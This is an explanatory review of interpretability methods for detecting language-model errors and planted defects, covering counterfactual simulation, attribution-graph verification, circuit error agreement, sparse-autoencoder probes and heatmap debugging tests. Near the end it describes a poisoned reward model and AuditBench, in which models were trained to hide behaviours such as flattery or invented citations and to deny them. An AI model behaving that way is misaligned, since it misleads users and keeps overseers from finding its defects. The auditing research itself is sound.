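Mechanistic anomaly detectors flag unusual activity inside a model, but they don't identify the process that normally produces its answers. For a few simple tasks, researchers have a good idea of what that process is, so a program can check whether the model reached a particular answer by the process that usually produces correct ones. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) built two error detectors on this idea and tested them mainly on Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open language model.

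### Finding the variables behind an answer

One of Huang and colleagues' tasks asks the language model whether a price lies within a range, for example whether a $7.50 item costs between $5 and $9. They start with a high-level causal model, a short description of the steps that should lead from the question to the answer. The causal model for this task has two intermediate variables, *P* and *Q*. *P* is true if the price is above the lower bound, *Q* is true if it is below the upper bound, and the answer is "yes" only if both are true.

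This description is a hypothesis about the network, so the next step is to find where, if anywhere, the network holds the values of *P* and *Q*. Distributed alignment search does this by copying activity from one run of the model into another. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, compare it to debugging, where a programmer could pause a program on two different inputs, copy a variable's value from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes as it should.

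A language model has no labelled variables, so the method has to learn which part of its activity to copy. Let **r**<sub>base</sub> be the activity at some layer and word in the run that receives the value, and **r**<sub>source</sub> the activity at the same place in the run that supplies it. The method learns a small set of directions, the rows of a matrix **R**, and replaces only the part of the activity that lies along them:

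$$\mathbf r_{\text{new}} = \mathbf r_{\text{base}} + \mathbf R^\top \mathbf R\,(\mathbf r_{\text{source}} - \mathbf r_{\text{base}})$$

Suppose the base prompt asks whether an $8 item costs between $10 and $15. *P* is false and *Q* is true, so the model answers "no". The source prompt is about the $7.50 item, and *P* is true there. Copying *P* from source to base should change the answer to "yes", because $8 is already below $15. The method uses 10,000 such pairs, all from prompts that the model answers correctly, to adjust **R** so that the answers match the causal model's predictions as often as possible. For the price task, copying worked best at the whole-number part of the item's price, in layers 8 to 10 for *P* and layers 11 and 12 for *Q*.

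### Counterfactual simulation and value probing

Counterfactual simulation uses these locations to check a new answer. Suppose the new prompt has pound signs instead of dollar signs, and the model answers "yes" to a £7.50 item in a range of £5 to £9. The detector then goes through four steps:

1. It records the model's activity at the locations of *P* and *Q*.
2. It picks *k* ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly.
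3. It copies the new prompt's *P* into each of them and lets the model finish its answer, then does the same separately for *Q*.
4. It counts how often the result matches the causal model's prediction.

For each variable, the score is

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf 1\big[\hat y_i = y_i^*\big]$$

where *ŷ<sub>i</sub>* is the answer after copying and *y<sub>i</sub>*\* is the answer that the causal model predicts. If the model said "yes" because the price passed both checks, then copying *P* should turn the "no" about the $8 item into a "yes". If the model said "yes" for some other reason, the location of *P* may hold no clear value, and the answer would often stay "no". A low score therefore marks an answer as suspect.

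Huang and colleagues noticed that when a price fails the lower-bound check, the model may answer "no" without checking the upper bound, so *Q* is not always informative.

Counterfactual simulation doesn't need any examples of wrong answers, which is an advantage when errors are rare. But it has to run the model *k* extra times for each new prompt. Value probing avoids the extra runs. It trains a linear classifier on correctly answered prompts to read the value of a variable from the activity along **R**. The score for a new prompt is the probability that the classifier gives to the likelier value:

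$$\text{score}(x) = \max_v \tau_v(x)$$

Here *τ<sub>v</sub>(x)* is the classifier's probability that the variable has the value *v*. If the classifier gives 98% to "*P* is true", the model seems to have determined that *P* is true. If it gives 55%, the model's internal activity lies between the patterns for true and false, and its answer is less reliable. The classifier learns to recognise the value of *P* without labels showing which of the model's answers were wrong.

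### Results on familiar and altered prompts

Huang and colleagues tested the detectors on five tasks. Besides the price task, the model had to name the person mentioned only once in a sentence, give the country of a city, answer multiple-choice exam questions, and follow an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books. Every test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

Causal features had no general advantage on familiar prompts. Counterfactual simulation was nearly perfect on names (AUROC 0.999) and did best on countries. An ordinary probe, trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's activity at the end of the prompt, did better on prices (0.955 to 0.907) and Harry Potter (0.940 to 0.919). The model's confidence did best on the exam questions (0.810 to 0.785).

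The differences were larger when Huang and colleagues altered parts of the prompt that should not affect the answer. They chose changes that noticeably reduced the model's accuracy. These AUROC values are for one change to each task:

| Task and change | Best confidence score | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, new currency sign | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Names, written in Chinese | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
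| Countries, different worked examples | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Exam questions, added distractor | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter, reworded question | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of ten such tests, and its average AUROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. The clearest example is the country task, in which each prompt began with two worked examples and Huang and colleagues varied which country these came from. When the examples used Vietnamese cities, the model was 89% accurate and the best confidence score had an AUROC of 0.93. When they used cities in Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the confidence score's AUROC fell to 0.74. The AUROC of counterfactual simulation stayed between 0.92 and 0.95 throughout.

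Value probing was less dependable. It reached 0.78 with the new currency sign, well above confidence, but only 0.61 with Chinese names, well below it.

The results on names and prices are less useful in practice than they look, because the causal models for these tasks fully specify how to get the right answer. Anyone who has one could write a short program to solve the task and compare its answers with the language model's. The country task is a better test, because knowing that the language model looks up a country isn't enough to work out which country is right. For the exam questions, the causal model covers only how the language model picks an option from a list, and the gain over confidence was small.

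Huang and colleagues also compared the detectors with confidence instead of combining the two, so they did not directly measure how much adding the detectors would improve on predictions from confidence alone. The gap on the country task is large enough that some improvement seems likely there.

Changing a model's answer by copying variables doesn't prove that the model ordinarily uses those variables. In a survey of related work, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which copying activity along one direction changed the answer through a pathway that is normally inactive.

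In Huang and colleagues' tests, the locations that were more useful for controlling the model's answer were usually also more useful for detecting its errors. Some locations in the early layers were exceptions. They gave strong control over the answer but were poor for detecting errors, probably because the model easily computes the variables represented there whether or not it answers correctly.

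### Follow-up tests in 2026

Campos and colleagues applied both methods to computer code. They asked two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, whether a program correctly solved a problem, and tried to predict which of the models' verdicts were right. They tested whether detectors trained on one programming language or benchmark worked on another.

For Qwen3-Coder, a probe on the causally located part of the model's internal activity beat confidence by 0.09 in AUROC when the programming language changed, and beat the best non-causal method by 0.04. No method was clearly better than the others on gpt-oss, and none transferred reliably between benchmarks. The gain on Qwen3-Coder came from locating the causal activity, and simulation, which copies that activity into other runs, added nothing. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, had found that simulation did much better than value probing.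 The causal methods can therefore help beyond simple text tasks, but it is hard to predict for which models.

In *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026) tried a method that needs no causal model of the task. They used a tool that translates activity in a model's later layers into words the model is likely to produce, and found the word that came up in the most layers. They then pushed the activity towards or away from that word by increasing amounts until the answer changed. The smallest push that changes the answer is the answer's margin, and a small margin warns that the answer may be wrong.

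On questions about obscure facts, Llama 3.1 8B had an average margin of 0.127 for correct answers and 0.043 for wrong ones. The margins of the two groups overlapped a lot, so the AUROC was only 0.67. Across three models and five sets of questions, the AUROC ranged from 0.56 to 0.75. When the model answered the same question repeatedly, its answers tended to vary more if the margin was small, so the margin partly reflects ordinary uncertainty.

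### Classifying the computation behind a reasoning step

Huang and colleagues' detectors need a causal model for each task. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, instead let a classifier learn what the computation behind a wrong answer looks like. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), judges each step of a model's written reasoning. Someone who reads a justification has only the text, whereas CRV uses the activity that produced it. The method works as follows:

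1. It replaces some of the model's components, the blocks that process each word position separately, with transcoders. A transcoder learns to imitate the block's output, but does so through 131,072 features, of which no more than 128 can be active at once. This makes it easier to say what each feature responds to.
2. At the end of a reasoning step, it traces influence backwards from the model's output. The result is an attribution graph, a network of arrows that run from the input words through the active features to the possible next words.
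3. It keeps the parts of the graph that account for most of the influence and summarises them in numbers. These include how many features are active, how strongly and in which layers, how densely the arrows connect them, and how short the path is from input to output. The model's confidence in the next word is also among them.
4. A classifier made of many small decision trees learns from labelled steps which of these numbers go with mistakes.

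Zhao and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with arithmetic, Boolean expressions built from "true" and "false", and school word problems from GSM8K. The last two columns of the table use a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the wrong steps. The final column is calculated from their error rates and false alarms.

| Task | Steps that are wrong | AUROC, best baseline | AUROC, CRV | Correct steps flagged | Flags that are real errors |
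|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.2% | 0.588 | 0.759 | 79% | 0.2% |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.765 | 0.925 | 37% | 3% |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 0.626 | 0.702 | 80% | 8% |

CRV had the highest AUROC on all three tasks, and the gain on arithmetic was large. But wrong steps are rare, so even an AUROC of 0.925 means many false alarms. In 10,000 arithmetic steps, CRV would catch 114 of the 120 errors but also flag more than 3,600 correct steps. On the Boolean task, a flagged step is hardly more likely to be wrong than a random step. Stricter thresholds give better results, but the area under the precision-recall curve is still only 0.29 for arithmetic and 0.01 for the Boolean task. The Boolean test set contained only about 50 wrong steps, so its AUROC is a rough estimate.

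Because CRV includes the model's confidence among its inputs, its lead over the baselines could partly come from combining confidence with other information. Zhao and colleagues removed each group of numbers in turn to see how much it contributed to the arithmetic result. Without the group that contains confidence, AUROC fell from 0.925 to 0.896, still far above the best baseline. Most of the signal therefore comes from elsewhere in the graph. Removing the numbers that describe how the arrows connect had the smallest effect, lowering AUROC to 0.909, so the strength of individual features mattered more than the structure of the graph.

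The ordinary probes in this comparison were surprisingly weak, with an AUROC of 0.54 on arithmetic. On the other two tasks, they did best when applied to the layer that holds the input words before any processing. These results suggest that the probes got almost no information about errors from the model's activity. Similar probes did well in Huang and colleagues' tests on familiar prompts, so a stronger probe might close some of the gap.

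Another check suggests that CRV detects different things in different tasks. Zhao and colleagues also built the graph at the end of the previous step, before the model had written the step to be judged. For arithmetic, this lowered AUROC from 0.925 to 0.860, as expected if the mistake happens while the model writes the step. On GSM8K, AUROC stayed at 0.70. There, CRV may be detecting points where the model is likely to go wrong, perhaps because the problem is hard, rather than the faulty calculation itself.

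The signs of error also differ from task to task. A classifier trained on arithmetic had an AUROC of 0.57 on GSM8K, below the best baseline's 0.63, even though both tasks involve calculation. One trained on GSM8K scored 0.46 on the Boolean task, worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks together worked better, with 0.91 on arithmetic and 0.71 on GSM8K, but the Boolean score fell from 0.76 to 0.65. A developer would need labelled errors from every kind of problem the model might be given.

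CRV also takes too much computation for routine checking, according to Zhao and colleagues, who present it as a research tool. Training its transcoders required 32 high-end graphics processors, and the method has to build a new graph for every reasoning step.

CRV can sometimes help researchers locate the cause of a mistake. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied 7 by 14 too early. CRV flagged the step, and the graph contained an unusually active feature that Zhao and colleagues associate with multiplication. When they set this feature to zero and let the model continue, it added 14 and 7 first and reached the correct answer of 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. These are two chosen examples, so they don't show how often such repairs would work.

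*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) found a similar difference between graphs when models answer questions from retrieved documents. Correct answers had deep, densely connected graphs, while wrong answers had shallow ones in which a few nodes carried most of the influence. The graphs of correct and wrong steps overlapped more in Zhao and colleagues' data. Wrong steps mostly looked like a subset of the correct ones, but some correct steps had graphs unlike those of any wrong step. When graphs overlap this way, a detector can identify some correct steps more reliably than it can identify wrong ones.

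### Circuits that leave out the model's errors

An attribution graph describes one computation, whereas a circuit is a general account of how a model performs a task. Researchers usually test a circuit by replacing the output of each component outside it with, for instance, that component's average output over other prompts. If the model's answers mostly stay the same, they conclude that the circuit explains the behaviour. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* that this test can hide a serious omission, because most of the answers it uses are correct.

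They therefore measure agreement separately for the model's right and wrong answers. Let *ŷ<sub>M</sub>* be the full model's answer, *ŷ<sub>C</sub>* the circuit's answer and *y* the true one. Correct agreement and error agreement are

$$A_{\text{ok}} = P(\hat y_C = \hat y_M \mid \hat y_M = y), \qquad A_{\text{err}} = P(\hat y_C = \hat y_M \mid \hat y_M \neq y)$$

To count towards error agreement, the circuit has to give the same wrong answer as the model. A different wrong answer doesn't count.

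Their main example is a version of the name task. After "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the right continuation is "Sara". GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, chooses the wrong one of the two names in just under 1% of such sentences. Zhang and colleagues tested a well-known circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand, along with circuits from three automated methods:

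| Circuit | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The circuit found by hand reproduces fewer than one in six of the model's errors, although it agrees with the model on almost 99% of prompts and so looks like an excellent explanation. When it fails to reproduce an error, it must give the right name, since there are only two possible names. The automated methods were designed to match the model's full output, including its mistakes, but still missed most of the errors. EAP-IG did best, but its circuit has about 16 times as many connections as ACDC's.

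Models often make mistakes when their preference for one answer over another is weak, and removing any part of the network could then change the answer, even if the circuit is a good one. To account for this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct answer for which the model's preference was about equally strong. On these matched prompts, the hand-found circuit still reproduced 94.9% of the correct answers and 14.8% of the errors. For EAP-IG, the figures were 81.9% and 42.4%. Weak preferences explain part of the gap between correct answers and errors for EAP-IG, but almost none of it for the hand-found circuit.

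On some other tasks, the closeness of the model's decisions explains much more of the gap between errors and correct answers. A circuit with 2% of Llama 3.1 8B's connections reproduced 80.0% of the model's correct answers to hard science questions and 54.9% of its errors. But the circuit did no worse on errors than on correct answers matched for closeness, of which it reproduced only 46.7%. Circuits often miss errors, but not on every task. On a task of completing code documentation, one EAP-IG circuit reproduced slightly more of the errors (69.4%) than of the correct answers (65.6%).

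Zhang and colleagues also used an automated search to find parts missing from the hand-found circuit. The search added 63 attention-head outputs, each at a particular position in the sentence. On 26,000 new prompts, error agreement rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while correct agreement fell by 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind gave an error agreement of at most 41.3%. It was 20.4% when the original circuit was instead biased towards the repeated name until its correct agreement fell by the same 0.41 points.

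The added heads help explain how some of the errors arise. In the original circuit, certain heads send a signal that makes later heads less likely to copy the repeated name. The added heads bring in information about the object, such as the bone. This information can weaken the signal, so that the later heads copy "Courtney". When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with information from a sentence about a snack, the model gave the right name in 107 of the 137 newly explained errors. They couldn't identify which property of the object caused the errors.

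### Detecting an error without explaining it

Huang and colleagues used an account of how a model gets the right answer on a name task to detect its errors almost perfectly. Zhang and colleagues found that such accounts leave out most of what causes a model's errors. The two studies used different models and prompts, but their findings would be compatible even if they had used the same ones, because detecting an error only requires checking whether the normal mechanism produced the answer.

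Zhang and colleagues' own figures illustrate this. Suppose a program runs both the full model and the circuit, and flags every prompt on which they disagree. They did not propose such a detector, but its results follow from the agreement rates on their 26,000 prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong:

| | Original circuit | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Errors reproduced | 32 | 169 |
| Errors flagged | 193 | 56 |
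| Correct answers flagged | 170 | 276 |
| Flags that are real errors | 53% | 17% |

The original circuit would catch 86% of the model's errors, and more than half of the answers it flagged would be actual errors, even though fewer than 1% of the model's answers are wrong. It detects these errors well because it doesn't make them itself. The extended circuit explains the model's behaviour much better, but it would be a far worse detector if used the same way, because it usually makes the same mistake as the model.

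Counterfactual simulation can work in a similar way. It copies one variable into prompts where everything else is normal. If something outside that variable caused the wrong answer, the copied variable leads to a different answer, and the detector can flag the mismatch without any information about what went wrong. In the hospital sentence, a developer would learn from a flag that something had interfered with the usual choice of name, but would need Zhang and colleagues' tracing to find out that the object was involved.

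This kind of detector misses errors that arise inside the normal mechanism. If the model wrongly computed that £7.50 is less than £5, the location of *P* would hold a clear "false". Copying that value into other prompts would reliably produce "no", which matches the model's wrong answer, so a check against that answer would give a high score. Value probing has the same weakness because it measures how clear the value is, not whether it is right.

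The disagreement detector would also have to beat the confidence baseline, and nobody has compared the two. On the name task, the detector in effect checks the model's answer against a second, more accurate solution from the circuit. Few real tasks have a circuit more accurate than the model it comes from.

### Sparse-autoencoder features against plain probes

CRV depends on breaking the model's activity into separate features, which is also what sparse autoencoders are meant to do. If these features match real concepts, a detector trained on them should need fewer examples than one trained on raw activity, and should work better on unfamiliar inputs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested both expectations on 113 classification datasets.

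The procedure measures how much sparse-autoencoder features add to ordinary probing methods. A researcher trains probes on the model's raw activations using five ordinary methods, picks the one that does best on validation data, and records its AUROC on test data. The researcher then adds a probe that uses sparse-autoencoder features to the candidates and repeats the selection and test. The test AUROC should rise if the features are useful.

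When training data was plentiful, the procedure picked the sparse-autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The features also gave no meaningful improvement when examples were scarce or one class was rare. When some training labels were wrong, a sparse-autoencoder probe did no better than a plain one.

The features often did worse than a plain probe when the test inputs differed from the training inputs. For example, one feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the sentences were translated into French, because it responded to the English words and not to the idea.

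Kantamneni and colleagues think an earlier comparison by other researchers may have favoured sparse autoencoders because its baseline was weak. When the sparse-autoencoder probe used every word of a text and the plain probe used only the last, the sparse-autoencoder probe did better on 19.6% of the datasets. That share fell to 8.7% when they gave the plain probe a good way to use every word too.

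Most of these datasets concern properties of a text, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page, rather than whether a model's answer is right. The evidence about error detection is therefore indirect, but it agrees with Johnston and colleagues' finding that sparse-autoencoder features were no better than raw activity for flagging anomalies. The features' one success was on a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, where a single feature did considerably better than a plain probe on the mislabelled sentences. But the plain probe could also reveal that many labels were wrong.

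Later work mostly supports the negative result. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found that plain probes identified the known true features of artificial data with an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best sparse autoencoder. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that probes on autoencoders were still accurate when the autoencoders' main components were random instead of trained, much as probes had worked on a randomised BERT.

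Plain probes don't always beat the model's own confidence either. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that probes did better than output-based measures on questions that invite popular misconceptions, where a model may be confidently wrong, but that the two were about equal on standard questions. Looking inside the model seems to help most when its confidence is misleading, which fits Huang and colleagues' results on altered prompts.

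The poor record of sparse autoencoders has at least one clear exception. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studied a poisoned reward model, meaning a deliberately corrupted model that scores other models' answers. Detectors that used sparse-autoencoder features did far better than those that used raw activity, and neither a different classifier nor another way of compressing the activity closed the gap. The comparison covers one poisoned model and one dataset, so the advantage may depend on the kind of defect.

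## Tests on models with deliberately planted defects

A poisoned reward model is useful to researchers because they know what is wrong with it. Nobody can say for certain what caused a model's ordinary mistake. If an explanation points to the background of a photograph, there may be no way to check whether the background caused the error. When researchers plant the defect themselves, they know what a good explanation should reveal, and they can train a clean model for comparison.

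A planted defect is a reliable test of explanations only if the model learned it. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) paired sounds with unrelated background sounds during training, such as birds with wind, and checked whether the classifiers did worse without the background. They did for four of the five pairs, but not for dogs paired with clocks, so an explanation of the dog classifier that left out the clock would have been correct.

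### Defects in the data, the model and the input

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues sorted defects by where they enter the system. The training data may contain misleading coincidences or wrong labels, a programming error may overwrite the model's weights, and an input may be unlike anything in the training data. The researchers planted defects of each kind and tested 15 feature-attribution methods.

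They compared heatmaps using structural similarity (SSIM) and rank correlation. SSIM measures how alike two pictures look, from about 0 for unrelated pictures to 1 for identical ones. Rank correlation measures how similarly two heatmaps rank the pixels by importance.

To test the misleading coincidence, the researchers trained a small network on images of birds pasted onto a sky and dogs pasted onto a bamboo forest. The network classified the backgrounds with 97% accuracy even without animals, so it had learned to use the background to classify images. Heatmaps from 13 of the 15 methods had similarity scores between 0.44 and 0.70 when compared with an ideal heatmap that marked only the background. The other two methods scored below 0.08, but did well against a looser standard based partly on each method's own heatmap for the background alone.

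Heatmaps were much less useful for finding wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels and compared each affected image's heatmap with the one from a model trained on the correct label. The two heatmaps had a similarity between 0.73 and 0.99, presumably because the animal is the relevant part of the image under either label.

To imitate the programming error, they replaced the weights of a trained VGG-16 with random numbers, one layer at a time from the top. Some methods, including Guided Backpropagation, produced nearly the same heatmaps even after the top layers had become random. These methods keep only positive contributions as they trace influence back through the network. A developer who relied on them could fail to notice that a network was broken.

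In the domain-shift test, Adebayo and colleagues ran pictures of clothing through a network trained on clothing and through others trained on digits, on birds and dogs, or on ImageNet. For the plain gradient method, the heatmaps from the clothing and digit networks had a visual similarity of 0.70 but a rank correlation of 0.001, so they looked alike even though their pixel rankings were unrelated. This may partly explain why programs such as GAIA can find unfamiliar inputs from gradients when a person looking at a heatmap would not. But the test compares different networks on the same image, so it doesn't measure how well one network's heatmaps separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

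Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people, most of whom had experience with machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw photographs with each classifier's predicted breeds and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the classifier was ready for sale. They firmly rejected a classifier trained on random labels, one with a random top layer, and one applied to breeds absent from its training data. They mainly cited the wrong predictions and rarely mentioned the heatmaps.

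The fourth defective classifier relied on backgrounds, and the test photographs had the same backgrounds as the training data, so it was less likely to reveal its defect by predicting the wrong breed. Most participants noticed that the heatmaps did not highlight what they expected, but their ratings varied widely. With plain gradients, they rated a normal classifier 3.9 on average and the defective one 2.4. With Integrated Gradients, they rated the defective classifier slightly higher than the normal one, at 3.1 versus 2.8.

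Heatmaps therefore had some influence when the predictions looked fine, though sometimes in the wrong direction. Every participant saw heatmaps, so the study can't show how much they helped compared with seeing the predictions alone. Adebayo and colleagues also warn that people might rely less on predicted labels in tasks less familiar to them than identifying dog breeds.

### When the user doesn't know what to look for

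In the bird-and-dog test, the researchers knew to look at the background. *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) considers a harder case. An engineer receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays, but nobody has told her that it relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the image.

They used semi-synthetic data, meaning real images with an artificial signal added to one class. The images were hand X-rays sorted by the child's stage of development, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The signal was a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. They counted the blur as non-visible because it is so easy to overlook. To confirm that a network had learned the signal, they calculated

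$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x^+) = j \mid f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here *j* is the class that carried the signal in training, and *x*<sup>+</sup> is the image *x* with the signal added. If adding the tag to 100 X-rays of older children changed 90 predictions to "pre-puberty", the score would be 0.9. A network counted as defective if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

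The study tested three kinds of explanation. The first was feature attribution, for which it used four methods. The second was TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class's score is to a concept that the user defines with example images. The third was a ranking of training images by their influence on a prediction.

For heatmaps, Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity in three comparisons. These are results for the hand X-rays:

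| Measure | Heatmaps compared | Better if | Gradient, tag | Guided Backpropagation, tag | Gradient, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Defective network's, for an image with the signal, and an ideal heatmap | High | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| Cause for concern | Defective and normal networks', for an image without the signal | Low | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| False alarm | Defective and normal networks', for an image with the signal | Low | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 |

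The heatmaps highlighted the tag reasonably well in images that contained it but mostly missed the blur. They also highlighted the tag for normal networks that didn't use it. For the gradient method, a normal network's heatmap had a similarity of 0.56 to the ideal heatmap for a defective one. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps do not reveal the tag to someone who sees only images without it, but their cause-for-concern figures are hard to interpret. By their rule of thumb, a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, so the gradient heatmaps of the defective and normal networks looked quite different. But two normal networks might differ just as much, and a user with only one network has no second set of heatmaps for comparison.

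TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, with fewer false alarms than heatmaps, but had trouble detecting the blur. If the user tested only ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist, its results did not differ significantly between defective and normal networks. The ranking of training images could reveal all three signals, but only if the user started from an image that contained the signal and noticed that the top-ranked images had it too.

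The study then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a model for deployment. Half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. One group knew about possible spurious signals and the other did not. The median ratings, again from 1 to 5, were:

| Participants saw | Not warned, normal model | Not warned, defective model | Warned, normal model | Warned, defective model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
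| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the defective model. The study therefore concludes that the methods are ineffective at detecting unknown signals. But even without a warning, all three kinds of explanation lowered the defective model's median rating from 4 to 3, a statistically significant difference from the predictions-only group in each case. Heatmaps and concepts made people somewhat more doubtful of the defective model without lowering the normal model's median rating, though not doubtful enough to stop a deployment.

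### Why a trained classifier succeeds

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reached a more favourable conclusion by replacing the human reader with a program. For each planted signal, they trained 100 defective and 100 clean networks from different random starting points. They then trained a classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to tell whether an explanation came from a defective or a clean network. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on new images and the remaining 60 networks, and guessing would score 0.5.

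The score comes from information theory. If the classifier were ideal, its average loss in bits would be

$$\ell = 1 - D_{\text{JS}}(X_{\text{clean}}, X_{\text{defective}})$$

where *D*<sub>JS</sub>, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two sets of explanations have the same distribution and 1 when they never overlap. Cardozo and colleagues used accuracy instead because real classifiers were seldom good enough for this equation to hold.

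The images showed simple computer-generated shapes, and the signals were a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole picture. The table gives the scores for the square. The last column covers the hardest images, which did not contain the square and came from a class whose training images never contained it.

| Images | Explanation | All images | Hardest images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes | Heatmaps | 0.80 | 0.59 |
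| Flat shapes | Influential training images | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Flat shapes | Concepts | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Three-dimensional shapes | Heatmaps | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Three-dimensional shapes | Influential training images | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Three-dimensional shapes | Concepts | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The score on the hardest three-dimensional images was perfect, even though a person would see no obvious sign of the defect in their heatmaps, so the heatmaps must contain information that people miss.

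Much of the disagreement with Adebayo and colleagues comes from differences in what is known about the defect in advance. The classifier was trained on explanations of 140 networks, labelled by whether each network had the defect, and the defective networks in the test had that same defect. The engineer with the knee X-rays has one network and no labelled examples. The classifier's success therefore doesn't show that anyone could recognise a new kind of defect.

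The studies also set different standards. Cardozo and colleagues count any result clearly better than guessing as evidence that explanations carry information, whereas the user study required people to reject the model. Defects may also be easier to detect in networks that classify simple shapes than in networks that read X-rays. The main score compares explanations with guessing, not with a classifier given only the networks' predictions and confidence, so it doesn't measure how much the explanations add to those outputs.

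Cardozo and colleagues fairly criticize the earlier similarity measures. In a test with artificial heatmaps, the known-signal measure barely separated pure noise (0.965) from a perfect explanation (1.000), while the Explainer Divergence Scores were further apart, at 0.51 and 0.82. The similarity measures also use different units for heatmaps, concepts and training images, so they can't show which kind of explanation is best.

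### Newer methods for images, sound and text

Several tests from 2025 and 2026 produced better results, mostly for defects that the user already suspects. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) addresses the false alarms, which can arise when a probe finds a concept in a network's internal activity only because the concept tends to occur with the diagnosis in the test images. ICON estimates how much of the variation in a layer each concept explains after accounting for the diagnosis and the other concepts.

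Rane and colleagues added an artificial microscope lens to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images in a skin-cancer dataset and trained a network on each version. ICON's estimate of the lens's importance to the output rose from about 0% to 43%. For the network trained without the lens, the estimate stayed below 1%, even when almost all the melanoma images in the test data had one. For the same network, a linear probe attributed up to 12% of the total importance to the lens.

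With ICON, someone still has to name the lens as a possible concept. ICON reports how much variation the named concepts leave unexplained, which may alert the user that something is missing. But a large unexplained share doesn't identify an unknown defect, because it could also come from real signs of disease.

*Hide and Seek* (2026) also reports that a newer method tracked a network's reliance on a planted shortcut more accurately than an older one. On a dataset of faces, as the shortcut became more common in training, the importance that the newer method gave to real concepts had a correlation of 0.85 with that reliance. The older method's correlation was −0.84, which is in the wrong direction.

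False alarms still occur. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), explanations located a planted cough in speech recordings with an AUC of 0.92. But in the example shown, the explanation for a model trained on clean recordings also gave the cough some importance. The paper suggests that this was accurate, since a cough may well affect the output of a model trained on few of them.

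Some methods try to find signals that nobody has named. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) summarises many heatmaps in a table of labelled image regions, and reports that this reveals shortcuts present in only a small fraction of images. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) ask a language model to propose suspicious patterns in a text dataset, each written as a short program. They keep the patterns that reliably correlate with a label, then edit each pattern out of some examples and check whether the classifier's prediction changes.

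UNMASK confirmed that BERT relied on nine of ten candidate patterns when judging whether one sentence follows from another, including two known weaknesses involving negation and shared words. These defects occurred naturally, and rediscovering known ones is a good sign. But UNMASK gets its evidence from the training data and the effects of edits, rather than from explanations of individual predictions. It is a strong alternative to the explanation methods in the earlier tests, but its results don't show that those methods have improved.

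### Planted behaviours in language models

The largest recent test of this kind, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), used 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each was trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations, and not to admit to it. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong, with or without an extra tool.

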